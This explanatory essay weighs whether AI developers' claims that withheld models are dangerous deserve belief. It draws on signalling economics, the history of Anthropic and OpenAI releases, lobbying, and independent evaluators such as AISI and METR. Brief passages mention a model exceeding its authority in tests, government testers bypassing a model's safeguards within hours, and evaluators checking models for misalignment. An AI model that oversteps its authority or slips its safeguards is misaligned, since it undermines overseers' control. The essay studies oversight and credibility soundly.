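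Ng writes in *Open platforms beat power plays* that Anthropic at first secretly weakened Fable's answers for people it detected doing research on language models. Transformer explains that the company hid the restriction to make it harder to get around. After widespread outrage, Anthropic disclosed the restriction but kept it. The secrecy could have misled honest researchers, who could not have known that the answers they relied on were deliberately worse.

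Anthropic cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States. That reason explains a ban on Chinese developers better than a ban on everyone outside Anthropic. The company may have been unable to tell Chinese developers from others, as the fraudulent accounts suggest. But it had vetted about 200 organisations for Glasswing, and could have vetted American universities and laboratories the same way. Offering to do so would make its national security explanation more believable.

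Transformer quotes an X user who said that acts of sincere caution "often look exactly like the actions you'd take to entrench your own power". It concludes that Anthropic's motive should matter less than who gets to decide. The restriction may not have kept determined rivals out for long. Researchers at AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours, though not necessarily the ones that enforced this restriction.

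Danger claims can also strengthen a developer's rivals. A US order required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, even Anthropic's own employees, and led Anthropic to suspend the model in June. The company's own warnings may have encouraged the order. Ng expects governments that lost access to invest in alternatives such as open models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* agrees and suggests that many countries would turn to Chinese AI.

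### What developers asked lawmakers for

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. He added that the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, a classification that would have exempted it from the strictest requirements.

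OpenAI's lobbying in Europe contradicts the accusation that it wanted heavy regulation. Critics can still accuse it of preferring a future licence it could help design to an immediate law that would burden its own products. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this preference, but so does an ordinary dislike of being regulated.

Two California bills on catastrophic risks from AI provided a clearer test. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

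| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Anthropic | Said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
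| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Belonged to a trade group that opposed it; Meta later called the law a positive step |

Google and Meta fought SB 1047, even though they could afford the paperwork more easily than anyone else. If safety laws protected the largest companies, both should have welcomed the bill. Executives at most of the big technology companies had also publicly played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if they thought the fear was good for business.

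Anthropic is a better candidate for a bootlegger, since it supported both bills. But it was much smaller than Google and Meta in 2024, so a fixed cost would have burdened it more. It also already wrote safety plans and tested its models voluntarily, so the law would have required less new work from it than from a company that did neither. Its support is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though it isn't clear that Anthropic was sacrificing anything.

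The two companies still differed in July 2026, when they backed different versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version required independent tests every six months and allowed the state to sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's version had neither provision. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Such rules could add to developers' duties, or reduce them if they replaced stricter state laws, so the call alone doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted more regulation.

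### Do the laws exempt small developers?

California's size thresholds exempt nearly every start-up and university. Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. It also excuses open-source models below that level from some of the paperwork. A federal bill discussed in *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, although a regulator could move the thresholds, according to one early analysis.

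Ng is still unpersuaded by the European law. He told Global Venturing that executives at a very large American company had told him privately, "This is great, because we could be the only ones with resources to comply". If the quotation is accurate, it is direct evidence that at least one company thought like a bootlegger. But Ng did not name the company, and the remark shows only that it welcomed the law, not that it invented a danger to get it passed.

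The exemptions also fail to address one way that danger claims could keep rivals out. Many small companies and researchers build on open-weight models that large developers publish. If a law stopped those developers from publishing them, the small companies would be exempt from its paperwork but would lose the models they depend on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

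This became an active dispute in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those warning that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Anthropic had not signed an open letter in favour of open weights.

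Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic (2026) that the company had never advocated such a ban. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said it would not make anyone safer, because the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and spoke favourably of proposals to exempt models built by start-ups and academics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called this an attempt to draw a narrow line.

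Rejecting the most direct form of protection counts in Anthropic's favour, though it gave up little by doing so when so many companies were defending open models. Two of Amodei's other proposals, tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would hold back Chinese competitors. The effect of mandatory testing would depend on what counted as a pass. If a model could pass because its safeguards blocked dangerous requests, a closed model might pass where an equally capable open one failed, since users can strip the safeguards from open weights. That result would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

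### The accusers' own interests

The people who accuse developers of using danger claims to keep rivals out also have money at stake. Andreessen's firm and Ng's fund both invest in AI start-ups. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away its Llama models and competing with companies that sold access to theirs. Jensen Huang, who promoted the July letter, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells processors to people who run open models as well as to laboratories that keep theirs closed.

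Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* admits that "everyone in this fight is self-interested", and Foundation Capital is itself an investor. The paper points out that a few laboratories sell models, while most other companies pay for them and so want them to be cheap. It adds that OpenAI signed the letter while reportedly lobbying with Anthropic against Chinese open models.

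Yandle's pattern therefore appears on both sides. Researchers such as Venkatasubramanian want open models for the sake of science, and chip makers and investors want them for profit.

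## When does a self-interested danger claim deserve belief?

Almost everyone who argues about withheld models has something to gain, so a reader who ignored interested parties would have few sources left. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer. They found that the buyer can sometimes believe the seller, depending on what the seller would lose by making a false claim and whether anyone could expose it.

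### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call statements cheap talk when speakers can make them freely and nobody can check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act without knowing it. The sender can say anything, but the receiver knows what the sender wants and discounts the message accordingly.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same outcome, but the message conveys nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Sobel and Crawford showed that between these extremes, the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies.

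Suppose a model's danger lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants its precautions to match the danger. The developer wants precautions 0.1 higher than that because some extra alarm helps its business. It cannot credibly report an exact figure, since it would always be tempted to inflate it. At best it has two believable messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public responds to each message with precautions at the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. The boundary is 0.3 because a developer whose model has that level of danger wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If the developer wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the true danger, the public could learn nothing from its claims.

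So a biased developer's warning can still be informative, but it is imprecise. In the example, "high" covers everything from a moderate danger to an extreme one.

Danger claims carry some risk for the developers who make them. Investors can sue over false statements, and frightening ones can provoke governments, as may have happened when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to claims that a speaker can withhold but not falsify. Between these extremes, a speaker who faces some penalty for lying still tends to exaggerate.

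### When an action is more convincing

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can convince people when words would not. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Education doesn't make either group better at the job, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

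Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to earn an extra 1, so they don't get it. A more productive worker does, because they spend only 0.75 for the same raise. Employers can therefore use education to tell the two groups apart, even though it taught nobody anything useful. If education cost both groups 0.5 a unit, everyone would get it and employers could no longer tell them apart.

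An expensive action is therefore convincing only if it is less worthwhile for someone whose claim is false. Suppose that releasing an AI model earns its developer 100, and that withholding it as dangerous brings publicity worth 40. If the model is dangerous, releasing it also costs the developer 80 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. The table uses these invented numbers to show what a developer would do with a safe model and with a dangerous one.

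| Situation | Value of releasing | Value of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, enough computing capacity | 100 | 40 | Release |
| Dangerous model, enough computing capacity | 100 − 80 = 20 | 40 | Withhold |
| Safe model, scarce capacity | 30 | 40 | Withhold |
| Dangerous model, scarce capacity | 30 − 80 = −50 | 40 | Withhold |

A developer with enough capacity to serve many customers withholds a model only if it is dangerous, so outsiders can believe the danger claim even though the developer profits from the publicity. A developer without that capacity earns only 30 from release and does better by withholding even a safe model, so outsiders learn nothing from its decision. Anthropic may have been close to this position in April 2026, judging by the computing contracts it signed around then.

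A developer that sells a model to selected customers loses less revenue by withholding it from everyone else. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-Rosalind is therefore weak evidence of danger, because many of the model's likely buyers could still get access.

Real companies are less predictable than those in the table, so probabilities are more useful here. Suppose a reader thinks 20% of new models are dangerous and that developers withhold 90% of the dangerous ones. If developers also withhold 10% of safe models, then out of every 100 models they withhold 18 dangerous ones and 8 safe ones. The chance that a withheld model is dangerous is 18 in 26, or about 69%. If they instead withhold 60% of safe models, to gain publicity or because capacity is scarce, they withhold 48 safe models along with the 18 dangerous ones, and the chance drops to about 27%.

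How much a withheld model should worry readers depends on how often the same developer would have withheld a safe one. Evidence that the developer had spare computing capacity or lost sales by withholding the model lowers that estimate and makes the danger claim more believable, while evidence that it was short of processors raises the estimate.

### Short delays and long ones

A short delay is weaker evidence of danger than a long one, because the publicity comes at once, while lost sales grow with each month of delay. Suppose the model in the example would earn 10 a month for ten months before a better one replaced it. A developer with a safe model could announce a danger, wait two months, lose 20 in sales and gain 40 in publicity. A six-month delay would lose it 60 in sales for the same publicity, so it would rather release the model at once. A developer with a dangerous model would accept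 either delay if it could use the time to build safeguards that avoid the loss of 80. In this example, only a delay of more than four months would distinguish the dangerous model from the safe one.

How long a model sells well matters as much as how many months its developer withholds it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning, and Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, so even a two-month delay could take up a third of a model's best-selling period. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nearly nine months in 2019, but it was not selling the model, so it lost little revenue by waiting.

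A short delay doesn't show that the developer invented the danger, since it may have finished its safeguards quickly. But a short delay adds little evidence beyond the developer's word. Outsiders also don't know how long a delay will last when a company announces it. An open-ended warning gets its full publicity on the first day, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes.

### The first Claude, withheld without an announcement

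A developer that withholds a model without telling anyone gets no immediate publicity. Without that publicity, even the developer of a dangerous model in the example would release it, because earning 20 is better than earning nothing. A company that quietly withholds a model must expect release to cost more than it earns, or have some other reason to wait.

Anthropic withheld its first Claude model in this way. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic began offering Claude once the model was less far ahead of what the public could already use.

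Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed this delay in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it fails to follow through. This differs slightly from Spence's definition because it emphasises the loss from backing down. The paper distinguishes four types of costly signal.

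| Type of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It damages its reputation if it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test models |
| Sunk costs | It pays from the start | Building large test facilities |
| Installment costs | It pays in the future | Continuing to verify how AI systems behave |
| Reducible costs | It pays at first but can recover some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

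The paper classed the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic was giving up possible future revenue. It credited Anthropic with avoiding "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to encourage, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

The delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, but the company may have given up much more money than it expected to. In 2022 it was about a year old, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot. Anthropic also benefited eventually, because it described its restraint in public just as it was starting to sell Claude.

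Anthropic's restraint is also weak evidence that Claude itself was dangerous. The company worried mainly that releasing an advanced model would push competitors to move faster, which could be a good reason to withhold even a harmless model. Its policy on this was also unclear to outsiders. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field without leading it. The commenter asked how this fitted with releasing a model that seemed better than anything the public had.

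OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in 2026, but the announcement drew attention to a defect, so a developer with a sound model would have had little reason to make it. The successor arrived only 50 days later, so OpenAI gave up fewer sales than if it had kept customers on the old model for longer.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was also a member of OpenAI's board. The paper criticised the excitement around ChatGPT and compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Sam Altman reprimanded Toner in an email. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic policy advice.

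Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board in October 2023, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). According to The Decoder's summary of a New Yorker account, he gave some directors the false impression that others supported her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November, partly because it no longer trusted him, but he returned four and a half days later and Toner lost her seat.

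If the reports of the email are accurate, Altman thought that a few pages comparing two companies' caution could hurt OpenAI with a regulator. A reputation for caution is therefore useful to a developer, and companies have a reason to acquire one while giving up as little as they can. That makes it more important to look at what a company gave up than at how careful it sounds.

### Promises made in advance

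A developer can make its later decisions more believable by saying beforehand what would make it stop. If it sets the rule before it knows how a model will perform, it cannot design the rule to suit that model. Outsiders can also compare its conduct with the rule. But the rule restrains the developer only if breaking or rewriting it would seriously hurt the developer.

Suppose releasing the dangerous model in the earlier example would reduce its developer's payoff by 50 instead of 80, because more of the harm would fall on other people. Release would then be worth 50 to the developer, which would prefer it to the 40 it gets from withholding. If the developer had promised to withhold such a model, and the trust lost by breaking that promise would lower the payoff by another 15, release would be worth only 35 and it would withhold the model. But if rewriting the promise would lower the payoff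 by only 5, release would be worth 45, so the developer would rewrite the promise and release the model.

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

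On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This reason has some merit, because if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model, one company's pause prevents little harm and may leave a less careful company in the lead. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. If a developer drops the promise once competition makes it hard to keep, the promise was weaker than it looked.

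*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise.

TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regarded the change as a broken commitment, and that some concluded laboratories' safety commitments were worthless. Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Any commercial penalty was too small to show in Anthropic's sales, which were growing rapidly. A company that can drop its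 best-known promise without losing many customers will find it harder to convince people that it will keep the next one.

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains commitments. It provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework in its announcement. These provisions could give outsiders more information than the old pledge did, even though they bind the company less.

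Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview six weeks after removing the pledge, so the pledge could not have forced that decision. A voluntary restriction can be better evidence of what a company believes now than a required one, since a company bound by a pledge might withhold a model it privately thinks is safe. But a voluntary restriction gives less assurance about the next model, because the company can decide differently.

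Unwritten promises are even harder to enforce. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders led early investors and staff to believe the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke a promise or the investors and staff misunderstood.

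Laws are harder for a developer to change than its own policies, because it can lobby for a change but cannot make one alone. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Reputation and false alarms

A developer that expects to make more danger claims has a reason to be honest about the current one. Sobel examined this in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, the receiver deals repeatedly with a sender who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. A friend tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth for a while, to build trust, and lies when the stakes are high enough. The enemy loses all credibility once the receiver discovers the lie.

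A developer's record of accurate statements is reassuring but not conclusive, especially if the new claim matters much more than the earlier ones. For instance, Anthropic has shown that most of the flaws it reported were real. That record should make readers more willing to believe its next count of flaws, but it is weaker support for a claim that could persuade a government to restrict Anthropic's competitors.

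Reputation also works only if people eventually discover which claims were false. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, withholding 10% of its safe models, or promotional, withholding 60% of them. Both kinds withhold 90% of their dangerous models, and a fifth of all models are dangerous, as before. A model the developer withholds then has about a 39% chance of being dangerous. If outsiders later establish that the model was safe, the odds that the developer is promotional rise from even to six to one, and the next model it withholds has only about a 30% chance of being dangerous.

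One false alarm reduces trust without destroying it. But outsiders can seldom show that an alarm was false if the developer never releases the model. They may also mistake a qualified warning for a confident one. For example, people often cite GPT-2 as the first false alarm, though OpenAI wrote at the time that it was not sure it was right to withhold the full model.

A warning can also be justified even if nothing happens. If a developer says there is a one in five chance that its model is dangerous, and is right about the odds, four out of five such warnings will be about safe models. Critics should count those four against the developer only if it claimed to be more certain. Developers could make their warnings easier to judge by attaching probabilities to them. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" is compatible with a 2% or an 80% chance of danger, so it would be hard to show that the company was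 wrong.

### What to infer from missing evidence

A developer can also publish evidence for its claim, and if it doesn't, readers can sometimes learn from that. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a seller who can keep quiet about a product's quality but cannot lie about it. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by publishing its quality. That leaves only sellers below 50 silent, so buyers lower their estimate for them to 25. Sellers above 25 now publish too, and this continues until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this unravelling.

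By this reasoning, a developer that boasts of a dangerous capability but publishes no results probably has poor results. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) credit Sanford Grossman with reaching the same argument independently in 1981 and list its two assumptions. The first is that the seller always has the information and buyers know this. The second is that publishing it has no drawbacks for the seller. Neither can be relied on for AI models.

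A developer may lack the information because it has not run the right test. Suppose half of all sellers have never measured their product's quality, and buyers cannot tell which. Sellers who know their product scores below about 41 can then keep quiet and pass for those who never measured. Buyers estimate a silent seller's product at about 41 instead of 0.

Publishing evidence can also do harm, especially when it would help attackers. Anthropic could not safely describe thousands of unpatched flaws in April 2026, so withholding the details was not a sign of bluffing. Omitting the overall false-alarm rate was more suspicious, since that figure would not have helped attackers. The rate turned out to be low, and the company may have lacked a reliable figure in April because people had checked so few of the findings.

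OpenAI's silence about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to justify on security grounds, because reporting how often the model exceeded its authority in tests probably would not have helped an attacker. But competitors and customers might have used those figures against OpenAI, which gave it a commercial reason to keep them private.

### The opposite incentive

Developers profit from making a model sound safe as well as from making it sound dangerous, though critics of danger claims usually worry about exaggeration. Customers are more willing to give a model access to their files if it sounds safe, and regulators have less reason to delay it. This incentive is strongest just before a release, when admitting a problem would be most expensive.

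Two accounts describe Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving false information about safety reviews. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. She said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

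Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman also failed to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Toner said directors had learned about the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If the company's own directors had trouble getting this information, outsiders who rely on its announcements are in a worse position.

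These accounts come largely from people who had clashed with Altman. The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But the case was mainly about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati's account was accurate.

Developers can have too little reason to withhold a dangerous model, even if everyone involved is honest, because much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose releasing a model would bring its developer sales worth 100 and do damage worth 500, of which the developer would bear a tenth. Releasing the model would leave the developer with 50, while withholding it would bring publicity worth 40, so the developer would release it. It would withhold the model only if it had to bear more than 60 of the damage. A decision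 to release is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

A developer can overstate a danger at one time and understate it at another. In April 2026, a warning about Mythos Preview could impress the software companies that Anthropic wanted as partners. By September, with its share sale approaching, Anthropic was promising customers fewer interruptions. Statements that conflict with what a company is trying to sell at the time deserve more weight, such as OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

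Safety claims also need support from costly actions. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers, governments and competitors would benefit if a developer could credibly show that its systems are not a significant danger to others. Grossman's 1981 work on warranties suggests one method. A seller's promise to pay for any defect costs little unless the product is bad. An AI developer could similarly agree to pay for damage its model causes. This would work less well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover.

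## How can outsiders check a claim about a model they cannot use?

Outsiders need one kind of evidence to check what a model can do, another to check how much harm its release would add, and another to check how much withholding it would help. Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors argued in 2020 that AI developers should make verifiable claims, which other people can support or undermine with evidence. They proposed ten ways to make this easier, including outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared records of accidents. Several of these can work even if the public never gets the model.

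### What a developer can publish

An error rate is the easiest evidence for a developer to provide. If a model reports flaws in software, readers need to know how many reports people checked, how they chose them, and how many were wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave no false-positive rate and no breakdown of the flaws by severity, as flyingpenguin complained. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch*, in Tom's Hardware, objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews.

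Anthropic filtered the reports instead of drawing 198 at random, so readers could not apply the contractors' 89% agreement with the model's severity ratings to everything the model had found. This was a bigger problem than the small number of reports, because a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. A developer can avoid the filtering problem by drawing a random sample before anyone looks at the results, and by publishing how it did so.

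Readers also need a baseline, because a high score may only mean that the test was easy. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview had a 72% success rate at turning Firefox flaws into working exploits, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 1% figure shows that the test was hard for the best model then on general sale. Human baselines also help. For example, AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network attack.

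Comparing a new model with an older one helps show how much harm the new one could add, as well as how capable it is, because the older model's results show what the public could already do. The comparison is fair only if the older model gets the same time, money and tools. A developer that wants its new model to look impressive has little reason to work hard on the old one, so this is a good test for outsiders to repeat, and anyone can if the older model is for sale.

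A developer can also prove that it had a finding before revealing it. The developer publishes a hash (a short code calculated from the description) immediately and the description later, so outsiders can check that they match. Anthropic does this for the flaws that Claude finds. Changing one letter of the description gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second description with the same hash.

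Anthropic lists these hashes in a ledger on its public dashboard and computes them with SHA-3-512, a public standard. Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. Otherwise a developer could commit to a thousand guesses, reveal the fifty that turned out to be right and delete the rest.

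The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a particular finding in May, an outsider therefore needs a copy of the ledger saved in May. Developers could solve this by also posting each hash to an archive they cannot edit.

Patches are better evidence that the findings are correct, because a maintainer who writes a patch has examined the flaw and gains nothing by exaggerating it. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than its rate of confirmed findings, although patches take a long time to appear.

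Developers could use hashes for test results too. OpenAI gave no scores when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have published a hash of its full test report and promised to release the text a year later. That would have prevented OpenAI from rewriting the results to suit later events, though the tests themselves could still have been poor.

### From a test score to added harm

Most figures that developers publish are about what a model can do. A 2026 randomised trial by Hong and colleagues illustrates how much that can differ from what people can do with the model. They recruited 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

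In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group. AI models already scored well on written biology questions, so someone who saw only those scores might have expected the AI group to do clearly better.

The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI help had doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences. The trial tested only novices using models from mid-2025, so its result may not apply to novices using models from late 2026 or to trained biologists.

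Still, this kind of experiment tests the part of a danger claim that capability scores don't measure. No similar laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. A developer could arrange one for a withheld model by giving participants supervised access. The main obstacle is time. Recruiting people and running the experiments takes months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning. A company that expects to make a danger claim would have to prepare the trial before it finished the model.

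### Who chooses the tests, who pays, and who may publish

Government institutes are the most independent of the testers that developers have let in. The UK's AISI chooses its own tests, gets its money from the government and publishes results under its own name, so its tests of Mythos Preview were better evidence of the model's ability than Anthropic's. But AISI relies on developers for access, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism of one model so that it can test the next.

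Private evaluators have the same difficulty and also need money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. An evaluator paid by the developer risks losing a customer if it publishes bad news, while one that nobody pays may be too small to do the work.

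METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much the terms of a review matter. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. That is mildly reassuring, but the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic does not veto, so a favourable one is weaker evidence than it would be without the veto.

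METR had far better access for its second study, which measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the work covered three unreleased models, including Model 2, which Anthropic had said it did not plan to release. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can therefore study models the public has never used, if the developer gives them access.

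Readers can check little of that result for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to state its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on the redacted evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

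McCandlish's reason is plausible, but it also covers exactly the information a company would want to hide from competitors. In a passage translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should.

Relying on METR is still better than relying on Anthropic, because METR does not sell AI models and has publicly disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This suggests that Anthropic may have understated a danger, which readers could not have learned from the company's own conclusion. Readers would depend less on METR if a second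 group reached its own conclusions from the same evidence.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An outside tester normally sees what the company chooses to share. An embedded evaluator can also talk to staff, follow a model through training, and come across problems the company didn't mean to show.

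Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR this access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees can see much of what Anthropic's own risk team sees, and that Anthropic's staff may share almost anything except user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture.

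Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. The table compares some of the two companies' arrangements.

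| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
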